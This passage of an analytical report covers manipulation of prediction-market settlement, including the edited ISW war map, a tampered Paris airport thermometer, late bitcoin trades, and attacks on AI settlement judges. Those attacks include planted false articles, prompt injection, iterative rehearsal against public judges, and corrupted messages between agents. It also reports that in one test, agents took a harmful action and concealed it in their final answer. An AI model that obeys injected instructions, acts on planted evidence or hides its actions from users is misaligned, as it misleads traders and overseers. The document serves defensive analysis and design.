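| | Thin market, airport thermometer | Heavily traded market, official statistic | Heavily traded market, airport thermometer |
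|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts bought | 5,000 at 4 cents | 500,000 at 10 cents | 500,000 at 10 cents |
| Price of the contracts | $200 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of changing the source | $100 | $200,000 | $100 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 5% | 40% |
| Average payout | $3,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected penalty | $1,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Average result | $1,700 gain | $725,000 loss | $49,900 gain |

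The thin market offers little to win, but the attack is cheap and few people are watching. The official statistic is expensive to alter, and a false figure is unlikely to last until the payout because so many people know the true one. Heavy trading alone doesn't protect a contract, as the last column illustrates. Heating a thermometer costs the same however much traders bet on the reading, so a contract that wasn't worth attacking at launch can become worth attacking as trading grows.

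Some sources are people, who can be pressured to change what they report. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) mentions an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes. This kind of pressure takes little more effort than writing a message.

### A map edited overnight

In November 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a city in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. Settlement relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. According to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed a false Russian advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, and the advance vanished after the bet settled. Responsible Statecraft adds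 that the edit put a key intersection under Russian control, though nothing else indicated such an advance, and that the edit was gone by the following morning.

ISW confirmed in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) that someone had made an unauthorized edit on the night of 15–16 November, and apologized for it. ISW did not mention betting, name the person responsible or suggest a motive. Its dates also don't quite fit 404 Media's account, because 10:48 UTC on 15 November was early morning in Washington, well before the night ISW refers to.

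A false advance appeared on the map without approval, and ISW removed it. It is reasonable to suspect that someone made the edit to win a bet, but this is an inference from the timing. None of these accounts identifies a person who both edited the map and held contracts.

The rules of a related contract, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30?*, would have given little protection against such an edit. They allowed a second map, DeepStateMap, if ISW's became unavailable, but a false map that stays online is still available. They also stated that once Russia had captured the whole city, any later loss of control would not count. That rule makes sense in a war where towns change hands, but read literally, it could let a false edit that lasted one night settle the contract permanently.

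The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) now marks its map while staff are making changes and adds a different note when the day's version is final. An agent that read only final versions would probably have avoided the November edit, since ISW removed it before the next day's normal work began. But exchanges may no longer be allowed to use the map, because ISW's *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026) prohibits relying on its materials for transactional activities, including speculative markets. ISW publishes the map for research and journalism, and the bets had created a security problem for it.

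### A thermometer at Paris's main airport

Polymarket's daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris used a weather station that Météo-France, the national weather service, ran at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the reading jumped by 4°C and 5°C respectively, setting the day's high each time. On 15 April, according to Insurance Journal, the reading had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Traders bet roughly $1.4 million on the two days combined, and each day's volume was more than double the usual level for such contracts that month.

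*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim, 2026), a CNN report, says that one user won $14,000 on the first day and another bet won $20,000 on the second. Other outlets give slightly different amounts.

The evidence of interference is fairly strong. Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a police complaint based on physical findings about one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor's data. NPR (2026) reported that local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause. Members of weather forums guessed that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed the method. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reported that police had made no arrests by late April. The link between the winning traders and the sensor remains unproven.

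According to Clubic, the station had a one-metre-high fence beside a public road, and no camera covered the area. If the hairdryer theory is right, C was close to zero, and the risk of getting caught was almost the only deterrent. For an attacker with an even chance of winning $20,000, the attack would have been worthwhile unless the expected penalty exceeded about $10,000.

On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport. Aakash Gupta, a podcast host who analyses prediction markets, objected that this only replaced one exposed sensor with another, according to Clubic. The objection seems right unless Le Bourget's station is much better guarded, because an attacker would still need to alter only one instrument.

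Other people rely on the same readings. Airports use temperature data to calculate take-off distances and climb rates and to decide whether aircraft need frost treatment, as The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* explains. Ruben Hallali, one of the meteorologists who reported the spikes, was monitoring the station because his company certifies parametric insurance there. These policies pay when a measurement meets a set condition, without proof of loss. Like an agent settling the bet, an AI agent handling such a policy could apply the terms perfectly and still pay on a false reading.

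### A bitcoin price that traders could push

A trader can also change a settlement price by trading. The resulting price is genuine, so an agent that looks it up is right to report it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies this in the five-minute version of Polymarket's "up or down" contract on bitcoin. Until August 2026, this version compared single Chainlink prices from the start and end of each window, not averages. The researchers first posted the study on 30 June 2026 and have since extended it.

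Someone who holds Up contracts can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds, push the price above its opening level, and then sell the bitcoin. This costs only what they lose on the two trades. A hypothetical trader who buys $2 million of bitcoin and sells it for 0.05% less would lose $1,000 plus fees. A small push is often enough, because in half of all windows the price on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, ended within about 0.07% of where it began.

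Dai and colleagues combined more than 60 million transactions in the contract with trading records from Binance. Their main sample runs from July 2025 to April 2026, which includes the contract's launch on 12 February 2026. For each five-minute window, they compared the last ten seconds with the first 250.

After the launch, the net amount of buying or selling in the last ten seconds rose by 50% relative to the earlier part of the window. About a tenth of the price change in those seconds reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. Trades based on real news should have a lasting effect on the price, so the reversal suggests that many of these trades were made for another reason. The effects were strongest in the 6% of windows where the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents just before the close. In those windows, the late surge was about 3.9 times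 as large as in other windows, and a quarter of the price change reversed.

The researchers then labelled a window as manipulated if its late net buying or selling, relative to the rest of that window, was among the largest 10%. The table compares how often the less likely side won.

| Favourite's price ten seconds before the close | Underdog won, normal windows | Underdog won, large late trades in its favour |
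|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% |

In 804 windows, large late trades favoured the underdog. The underdog won about 280 more of these windows than it would have at the normal rates. These extra wins amount to just under 2% of all windows in the sample.

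These figures alone can't establish intent. A large late purchase moves the price whatever the buyer's reason, so windows with such purchases would produce more upsets even if no buyer cared about the contract. The 10% cut-off is also a convention, and it would label a tenth of the windows as manipulated in any period.

The profit estimates are even weaker. Dai and colleagues identify 821 of about 243,000 wallets as manipulators and calculate that they made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others. But they selected these wallets because each had made at least $2,000 in manipulated windows. If the winners had just been lucky, this selection would also show a large profit in those windows and almost none elsewhere. Because one trader's gain is another's loss, removing the winners also ensures that everyone else shows a loss. The reported $7.6 million loss by ordinary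 traders is therefore not a reliable estimate of the harm. A better test would select wallets using half of the manipulated windows and measure their profits in the other half.

Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the innocent explanation that professional traders were hedging, or buying bitcoin to offset their exposure to contracts they had sold. They argue that a contract priced above 90 cents just before the close leaves little to hedge, yet late trades often reversed the expected outcome of such contracts. They also argue that a hedger would buy gradually, whereas most of the buying came in a burst at the end.

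Changes to the contract's design provide stronger evidence. In the fifteen-minute version, which settled on the same kind of price, late net trading rose by only about 7%, and the researchers detected no effect on the price.

Their model explains why a longer contract should be harder to manipulate. Orders for bitcoin arrive one at a time. With probability π, an order comes from an informed trader, who buys if bitcoin's true value is above the level that decides the contract and sells if it is below. Otherwise the order is a coin toss. Each order therefore goes in the right direction with probability (1 + π)/2. The manipulator places one last order, which can decide the contract only if the earlier orders have left the price close to the deciding level. After an even number n of orders, that means exactly as many buys as sells, and the chance of this is

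C(n, n/2) × [(1 − π²)/4]^(n/2)

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange the buys and sells. If π is 0.3, the chance is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and about 1% after fifty.

Polymarket announced a different remedy on 30 July, two weeks after Bloomberg reported the study's findings. From 14 August, the five-minute contract settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. Over the next 79 days, the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. Large late trades against the favourite no longer made an upset more likely, and the researchers found no sign of traders spreading their pushes over the whole minute. Market conditions may have changed too, but the surge began when the contract launched and faded when pushing the price stopped being profitable. That pattern is hard to explain unless traders were trying to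 influence the settlement.

### Making a source harder to corrupt

Defences at the source work by raising the attacker's costs, lowering the chance of success or limiting the payout.

| Defence | What the attacker has to do | Cost to the exchange and traders |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent sources | Alter most of them at the same time | More data to obtain, and a rule for disagreements |
| Averaging over time | Keep up the change for much of the period | A result that is harder to follow, and no use for one-off events |
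| Waiting period | Keep the change unnoticed until payout | Winners' money stays locked up |
| Position limits | Spread the contracts over several accounts | Less trading, and identity checks |
| Fallback source named in advance | Alter the fallback too, or prevent the switch to it | A second source to maintain, and disputes over when to use it |

Using several sources protects best against manipulation when the sources are independent, meaning that altering one leaves the others unchanged. It would have worked well in Paris. If the contract had used the median reading from three stations, the attacker would have had to heat two thermometers in different places on the same evening. It did much less for bitcoin, where Chainlink was already combining prices from many exchanges. Traders buy bitcoin where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which keeps those prices close together,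 so moving the price on one large exchange also moves it on the others.

a16z crypto also recommends diverse and redundant sources for AI judges. Like Gensyn's design, its proposal would fix the model and prompt before trading begins. It would also list the permitted sources, so that traders can inspect them. This makes it harder for an exchange to change the rules midway, but it also gives attackers an exact list of what to alter. The smallest outlet on the list deserves the most attention, particularly if the prompt lets one report settle the question.

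Averaging is best suited to measurements that change continuously. A rise of 5°C that lasts 12 minutes adds only 1°C to an hourly average. But traders would have to accept a contract that settles on the highest hourly average instead of the official daily high. Established exchanges already use averages for short contracts. Dai and colleagues note that CME Group's hourly contracts settle on an average price over the last 30 seconds or the last minute.

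A waiting period is usually cheap. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up $1 million for a day costs about $137. Traders in five-minute contracts would mind much more, because they expect to reuse the money immediately. Waiting helps only if the source corrects itself or someone has the authority to reject its data. If Polymarket had waited a day and reread ISW's map, the false advance would have been gone. In Paris, members of the weather association Infoclimat flagged the first spike the same evening, but an agent that reread the station's data the next morning might well have found the same number. Waiting doesn't help with a bitcoin price at a past moment, because that price never changes.

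Position limits cap G. In the invented thin market, each contract costs 4 cents and pays 60 cents on average, so the attacker gains 56 cents per contract before paying $1,100 for the thermometer attack and the expected penalty. A limit of 1,900 contracts would make the attack unprofitable, but someone with two accounts could get around it. This is a serious weakness on a blockchain, where one person can open many wallets. Dai and colleagues had to treat each wallet as a separate trader because they couldn't tell who owned them. The wallets they identified as manipulators together made only about $5,100 per manipulated window. A limit would also have to be very low to discourage this kind of attack, and it would inconvenience many honest traders.

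A rule that switches to a fallback source only when the main one is offline, as in the Myrnohrad contract, does not protect against false data from a source that is still online. It may even help an attacker who can knock the main source offline and then alter a weaker fallback. It would be safer to pause settlement whenever two named sources differ by more than a set amount, such as 3°C between neighbouring weather stations.

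AI agents could help with this comparison because they can check many sources for every contract at little cost. But an agent that finds a conflict has no authority to ignore the source named in the rules. If a market's rules require the reading from Charles de Gaulle airport, an agent that uses another station's reading breaks them, even if that reading is correct. The rules have to state in advance what happens when sources disagree.

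### US rules on contracts that are easy to manipulate

US law allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This requirement, Core Principle 3, applies to designated contract markets, which are exchanges licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), such as Kalshi. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that these exchanges must also have the capacity to prevent manipulation once trading begins. Polymarket's offshore platform, which must exclude US users under a 2022 settlement, is not a designated contract market, so the standard doesn't directly govern its contracts.

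The law doesn't require the CFTC to approve each contract before it is listed. An exchange can certify that its own contract meets the requirements and sometimes list it the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's CFTC Probes Kalshi and Polymarket While Defending Prediction Markets*. The same procedure covers conventional products such as oil derivatives. This means that a company that earns money when people trade is the first to judge whether a contract's data source is safe.

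In March 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory letter asking exchanges to consult regulators before opening certain prediction markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2026). The letter created no new obligations, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets*. The law firm ZwillGen reads it as strongly encouraging exchanges to settle markets using official government reports or authoritative league data instead of a consensus of sources yet to be determined.

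Naming the source in advance reduces arguments about what counts as evidence. But an official source isn't necessarily secure. The Paris thermometer belonged to the national weather service, and the late shutdown page to a federal agency. An exchange could follow the staff's advice and still require several official sources to agree, if it named them all before trading began.

The CFTC also published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking in March, a non-binding request for comments before the agency drafts a rule. The notice covered manipulation, insider trading, margin and reporting, and comments were due by 30 April, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC Seeks Input on Prediction Markets as Staff Signal Heightened Scrutiny* (2026).

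In July, the CFTC cautioned exchanges against certifying products too broadly, IBTimes UK reports. Breadth matters because the risk of manipulation depends on the data source. For example, one filing for "the highest temperature in a named city" could cover dozens of weather stations, some behind secure fences and others beside a public road. A more useful assessment would estimate what it would cost to alter each station's reading and how much one trader could win by doing so.

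The CFTC is also investigating whether Kalshi properly notified it about dozens of proposed contracts. Kalshi calls the matter a procedural error involving a handful of contracts, many of which weren't live. By mid-November 2026, the CFTC had announced no charges.

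## Attacks on the agents themselves

A trader who can't alter the official record can still try to mislead the agents that read about it. In the payroll case, suppose the government's website correctly shows a first figure of 112,000. The trader publishes an article that gives the first figure as 87,000, and the search agent adds the article to the evidence packet. If the judges rely on it, they wrongly answer No.

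An attack on the agents can use a false claim about the event, an instruction aimed at an agent, or a corrupted message between agents. Kota tested none of these and lists attacks on the evidence as future work. The closest published tests since then appear to involve agents that forecast events or trade shares, so the success rates below are only indirect evidence about settlement.

### False pages

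A planted page enters the chain at the search step. Kota's system built each query from the contract's wording and gave all three voting models the same packet of sources, weighted equally. A false page that ranked high for such a query would reach all three, and adding more models would not help because they would receive the same page.

Early work on poisoned retrieval, such as PoisonedRAG (2024), made models give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker by adding text to the collection they searched. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) manipulated forecasts in the same way. They added false articles written by a language model to a collection of 17.4 million news articles. Three forecasting systems built on small open models then searched the collection to forecast 500 questions with known outcomes, two-thirds of them from Polymarket. The simulated attacker could publish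 articles but had no access to the models, the search software or the queries.

In one system, a single false article per question moved 56% of No-leaning forecasts across the 50% line to Yes. Five articles moved 74% and ten moved 89%. Some of these forecasts would probably have flipped without false content, since rerunning the system flipped about 12% of forecasts and five balanced articles on the same topic flipped 30% towards Yes. The share that flipped was therefore about 44 percentage points higher with five false articles than with five balanced ones.

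The system's relevance filter didn't help. It gave the false articles an average score of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because the false articles addressed the question directly. A second system with a stricter filter and more cautious instructions made better forecasts but was slightly easier to mislead. Its filter removed genuine articles at a higher rate than false ones, so false articles made up 3.7 of the 5 documents it kept, compared with 4.1 of 10 in the first system.

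Genuine reports of the outcome should make settlement harder to attack than forecasting. A false article published before an event has little to contradict it because no such reports exist yet, whereas one published after a major election would conflict with hundreds of them. The forecasting results probably apply better to the settlement of obscure contracts, where the planted page may be the only one that mentions the outcome.

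Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a GPT-4o mini agent that traded 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed its decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for generic instructions to ignore its rules. A false report of a chief executive's arrest changed its decision on all 15 stocks. Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the fact that the agent is instructed to act on news, so false news doesn't conflict with its instructions.

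Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines to the news feed didn't weaken the strongest attack, but none of those headlines contradicted the false claim. A trading agent also has a reason to act on a single report, because the opportunity may vanish within minutes, whereas a settlement agent can wait for confirmation and so can be made harder to mislead.

An attack may not need a false statement. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) describes attacks on agents that set prices for competing firms. The attacker changes how market information appears to the agent, without changing the underlying facts or adding instructions. According to Wang and Saxena, changing the number formats, the order of competitors or the commentary was enough to shift prices. Similarly, an article about payrolls could put the revised 87,000 in its headline and the original 112,000 far down the page. Every sentence would be accurate,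 but a short extract might contain only the revised figure, which is the wrong one for the contract.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent reads to make the agent treat it as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the retrieved pages as one stream of text. The attack can enter wherever a model reads outside material. An instruction in one of the web extracts in Kota's packets would have reached all three judges directly.

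*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models. The researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, writing text for an email, file or web page that the agent would read. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, didn't reveal it in its final answer to the user.

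Attacks succeeded in between 0.5% of attempts, for Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These exact rates may not apply today, because newer models have replaced the 13 tested and most of those ran with extended reasoning switched off. Capability and resistance to attack were only weakly correlated, a finding that may hold up better than the rates. An operator therefore can't assume that the most accurate judge is also hard to manipulate. The hidden attacks also matter for settlement because a judge's written explanation could look sound after a successful injection.

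A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. *IterInject* (2026) tested a method that revises an injection according to how the agent responds. Across 992 cases on four models, the initial text worked in 19, and revisions raised the total to 635, or 64%. Successful attacks took about three tries on average. The method succeeded in 86 of 248 cases against GLM-5.1 and 237 of 248 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

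### Corrupted messages between agents

If an injection takes control of the extracting agent, the judge may never see the page that contained it. The judge receives an ordinary message from the extracting agent stating that the first payroll figure was 87,000. A filter that inspects only web pages would miss this message, and the judge is instructed to rely on what the extracting agent sends.

In 2024, researchers described injections that copy themselves from agent to agent like a computer worm. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured how often several kinds of attack succeeded against a test system of six agents. Instructions in outside data, such as responses from other software, succeeded 43% of the time. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks designed to cascade through the system succeeded 28% of the time. The cascading attacks did the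 most harm when they worked, because one compromised agent caused the whole system to fail.

An attack that works on one agent doesn't always spread to the others. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), researchers tried to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret. Most attempts failed, and in one case where an agent revealed it, the other two didn't repeat it. In a second system, where a root agent coordinated others, one prompt failed in all five trials but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times. These are very small tests. The agents were also told to protect the secret, whereas a settlement judge is told to use the evidence it receives.

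Wang and Saxena compared four ways of organizing trading agents, using the same fabricated material on eight stocks.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed by the attack |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader | 28% |
| Three analysts who debate for two rounds, then a trader | 74% |
| Three specialist analysts, an aggregator and a trader | 9% |

The false story appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run of the three multi-agent systems. The chain and the aggregator did better because the final trader received a cautious assessment and did not act on the story. In the debate, the trader received what looked like agreement among three analysts. Kota had suggested that a fabricated source could persuade one debater and then spread to the others. Wang and Saxena's result fits this concern, though debate did only about as badly as a single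 agent.

The aggregator's 9% is a good result, but Wang and Saxena don't report how it responded to equally dramatic genuine news. Without an attack, it traded only one of the eight stocks, as the single agent did, so the test gives little evidence of whether it would act when it should. A system that dismissed every surprising report would also score well, but in settlement it would wrongly answer No whenever a surprising event happened.

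### An AI judge fixed in public

An attacker may have only one chance to mislead the AI judge of a live market, so it matters whether the attacker can rehearse. A proposal to make AI judges more trustworthy would also make rehearsal much easier. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with a16z's research lab, wrote the proposal, and a16z crypto published it in January 2026, according to ForkLog's *AI Can Democratise Prediction Markets*.

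In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Hall proposes that whoever creates a contract should choose a dated version of a model, the exact prompt and the sources it may use. A blockchain records these choices before trading starts. Traders can inspect them and stay out if they object. After the event, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

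This prevents the operator from switching to a more convenient model after seeing who would win, and the model has no money in the market, unlike some of UMA's voters. But a public judge gives an attacker much the same view as in Dziemian and colleagues' study, where participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability partly for that reason.

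Suppose, as an invented example, that each draft of an injection has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others. An attacker who can't rehearse and has one chance succeeds 0.5% of the time. One who tests 500 drafts on an exact copy of the judge has a

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

chance of finding at least one that works. The actual danger would be lower if some contracts resisted every draft, or if the final packet contained pages that the attacker hadn't expected. A fixed list of sources makes the packet easier to predict.

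One of the four objections Hall anticipates is that models make mistakes. He replies that a judge only needs to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known habits. Traders can price in a habit they can all observe, such as reading rules strictly. But the argument fails when only the attacker has found a weakness, because other traders can't allow for it and the attacker can buy contracts at a price that doesn't reflect it.

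Hall concedes that planted stories are a risk and relies on diverse, redundant sources to counter them. That is sensible but doesn't deal with injections. Even a reputable website may carry reader comments or advertisements, and a scraper that doesn't filter them out could pass an instruction in one of them to the judge.

His reply on poisoned training data is stronger. An attacker would have to influence the training text long before the contract existed, at considerable cost and with no guarantee of success. This is a good answer for one-off contracts, but somewhat weaker for subjects that recur on a known schedule, such as elections.

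The last objection is that contracts with different models and prompts would be hard to compare and would split up trading. Hall suggests letting creators experiment at first and then converge on well-tested defaults. Shared defaults would help traders, but an injection that worked on one contract might then work on many.

For its own version of a fixed judge, Gensyn extends the vulnerability formula to cover an attacker who picks a wrong answer beforehand. If ε is the model's error rate and ε* is the chance that it gives an answer the attacker wants, the vulnerability at the best voting threshold is

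ε*(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*)

With ten possible answers and a 5% error rate spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, this comes to about 0.55%. If all the errors fall on the answer the attacker wants, it rises to 4.75%. A Yes/No contract has only one wrong answer, so spreading errors can't help there. The formula also assumes a fixed error rate, which a rehearsed injection could raise.

Gensyn recommends audits of past questions, which would mostly measure ordinary mistakes. It also suggests paying people to find a judge's biases. Paying for successful attacks on a test copy of the judge would come closer to measuring the danger from attacks.

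Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* argues, in response to Hall, that AI judges can work only if their decisions are reproducible. Naming a model doesn't guarantee this if a company runs it on its own servers and can alter or withdraw it. Anyone who wanted to repeat a decision would also need the saved evidence packet, because web pages change. But reproducibility also helps attackers, because an attack that works in testing is then more likely to work on the actual decision.

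### Secret, multiple and random judges

Other arrangements make rehearsal harder but give up something in return.

| Judge | What traders can check before trading | What an attacker has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public model | The model and prompt | Fool a model that anyone can copy | Unlimited rehearsal |
| One secret model | Neither | Guess the model, or find an attack that works on many | Insiders can rehearse, and the operator can switch models |
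| Several public models that vote | All the models and prompts | Fool a majority | One false report may fool most of them |
| One model drawn at random from a public list | The list and prompts | Fool whichever model comes up | The answer may depend on the draw |

An operator who prefers secrecy could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and prompt when the contract opens, then reveal both after settlement. Traders could then confirm that neither had changed, but by that point it would be too late to decide against trading.

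Hiding the model protects less if the same attack works on many models. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several model families, but they also collected 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model and on none of the closed models. False reports seem to transfer between models more easily. Lu and Zhang used one model to write false articles, which flipped 76% of eligible forecasts in a system built on another. Wang and Saxena's strongest false stories, presented as ordinary headlines, changed 46% to 72% of decisions by four models from three companies.

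Drawing one model at random works better than a majority vote only against an attack that fools most of the models, and then only modestly. If an attack fools two of five models, the vote gives the right answer, but a random draw gives the wrong one 40% of the time. If the attack fools four, the vote is always wrong and the draw is wrong 80% of the time. An operator could combine the two methods by drawing a panel of three from a longer list after closing the evidence packet. This would make an attack harder to rehearse, but a convincing false report could still fool the whole panel.

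### Defences inside the system

Developers can train models to treat specially marked text as data and never as instructions, and a program can put every retrieved page inside those marks. This reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't remove it. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which a defence had a 0% attack success rate in earlier tests, but attackers who adapted to it got past it. The method also doesn't protect against a false payroll figure, because the figure contains no instruction.

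Tests can exaggerate how much it helps to mark suspicious text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its trading decision when Wang and Saxena put false news in a block labelled as adversarial, but it did so 46% of the time when the same news appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed. A settlement system can't apply the label in advance because the false page hasn't been identified yet.

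Restricting what each agent can do limits the damage an attacker can do by controlling one. The search agent might be able to return documents but not contact the judge, and the extracting agent might fill in fixed fields for the number, date, edition and source instead of writing free text. This would stop most of the attacker's instructions from reaching other agents. But a manipulated extracting agent could still enter 87,000 in the number field. The judge must also be able to answer Yes or No, so an attacker who manipulates it can still get the wrong answer they want. Restrictions therefore protect the system's money and its other markets better than they protect the answer in the market under attack.

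Recording where each claim came from lets a checker trace the 87,000 figure back to an unknown website, or discover that five articles repeat one original. Relying on the model to notice such problems in the record does little good. Lu and Zhang labelled the same false articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites or common outlets, and the forecasts moved by about 21 percentage points whichever label they used. The wording inside an article can matter much more. In a test on one stock, the success rate of Wang and Saxena's false report of an arrest fell from 100% to 0% when they removed wording that made it look like sourced breaking news. Since models can respond to the appearance of a credible source while ignoring the actual publisher, an ordinary program should check where a document came from.

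Lu and Zhang tested three defences on their first forecasting system. In the table, a flip is a forecast that crossed 50% towards Yes. Even without an attack, 12 to 13% of forecasts flipped.

| Defence | Attack | Forecasts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five false articles | 74% |
| Approved publishers only | Five articles from obscure publishers | 14% |
| Approved publishers only | Five articles with forged publisher names | 77% |
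| A separate forecast from each document, then the median | One false article | 18% |
| A separate forecast from each document, then the median | Five false articles | 52% |
| Filter for predictable, machine-written text | Five articles in a less predictable style | 67% |

The list of approved publishers worked well until the attacker forged the names, which was possible because the system relied on a label that came with each article. Fetching pages directly from an outlet's verified website would prevent this forgery, but it wouldn't help if the outlet itself published something false. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. A strict list also leaves some contracts without a usable source, because approved outlets may not cover a minor event.

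Making a separate forecast from each document prevents one false article from influencing how the model reads the others. Taking the median of those forecasts then limits the effect of false articles as long as they are a minority. When settling a market, however, the median would also suppress a single true report, just as a vote can. A better rule would ignore pages that don't report the outcome and compare only those that do. A conflict between one planted page and one genuine report would then be visible, and the system could pause.

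The text filter removed every false article written in the original style, along with 5% of genuine articles, but it missed most false articles written less predictably. It is also poorly suited to settlement, because it tests whether a machine wrote a match report rather than whether the report is accurate.

### What disagreement can reveal

Kota suggests that disagreement among judges might expose an attack. If a planted page misleads two of three models, the vote splits, and a system that sends split votes to human review would catch the case. If the page misleads all three, the result looks the same as ordinary agreement.

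Suppose a false page has a 60% chance of fooling each of three judges. If the judges respond independently, the page fools all three 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time, and the vote splits 72% of the time. If they always respond alike, it fools all three 60% of the time and the vote never splits. Judges that share a packet and make similar mistakes probably fall between these extremes. A more convincing page also causes fewer splits. If it has a 95% chance of fooling each judge, it fools all three about 86% of the time even when they respond independently.

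Separate searches can make it less likely that every judge sees an attacker's page, but the attacker can still reach them all by publishing several copies. An attacker who wants a delay needs to fool only one judge, because the disagreement would send a correct answer to human review.

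## When a case should go to a person

Escalation means handing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. One reason to escalate is a split vote among judges. A system that never escalated would pay out on all of its agents' errors. But human review takes time and money, people also make mistakes, and escalating every case would make the agents unnecessary.

### The break-even loss

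Let p be the chance that the system's answer is right and h the chance that a person's would be. L is the loss from a wrong payout, and C is the cost of a review. Paying out automatically has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. A review costs C whatever the answer turns out to be, and it still leaves an expected loss of (1 − h)L. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > C + (1 − h)L

This simplifies to (h − p)L > C, so the break-even loss is C / (h − p).

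If p = 0.979, about the accuracy of the most reliable group of answers in Kota's study, and we assume that h = 0.99 and C = $200, the break-even loss is 200 / 0.011, or about $18,000.

If a wrong payout would cost $5,000, settling automatically has an expected cost of 0.021 × $5,000 = $105. Review would cost $200 plus an expected loss of $50, or $250 in total, so the system should settle the case itself. In the payroll case, where $50,000 could go to the wrong side, the expected cost is $1,050 without review and $200 + $500 = $700 with it, so that case should go to a person.

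L is hard to define, because a wrong settlement gives one trader what another loses. An exchange that compensates the losers and can't recover the money from the winners loses the full $50,000. An exchange that refuses to compensate anyone loses only some customers and some of its reputation. If that exchange counts only its own losses, it will escalate too few cases from the traders' point of view.

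C should include the cost of delay, but this is usually small. Locking up $50,000 for five days at 5% a year costs about $34. The gap between h and p matters much more. If the reviewer is right 98.5% of the time instead of 99%, the break-even loss rises to about $33,000. If the reviewer is no more accurate than the system, review isn't worthwhile however much money is at stake.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

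The computer scientist C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970. It assumes that the reviewer is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. With h = 1, the system escalates a case when 1 − p > C/L. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for a two-way decision, where c, the relative cost of declining to answer, is C/L here. The system answers Yes if the probability of Yes is above 1 − c, answers No if it is below c, and otherwise passes the case on. If a review costs $200 and a wrong payout costs $1,000, c is 0.2, so the system decides only when it puts the chance of Yes above 80% or below 20%.

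Research on learning to defer drops the assumption of a perfect expert. Kota describes a method by Mozannar and Sontag that trains a model together with a second component that decides when to hand a case to the expert. The best policy is to do so whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model, which is the rule above with C set to zero. The method can also learn that a reviewer is good at judging football questions and poor at judging company law questions, but it needs records of that reviewer's decisions on many past cases.

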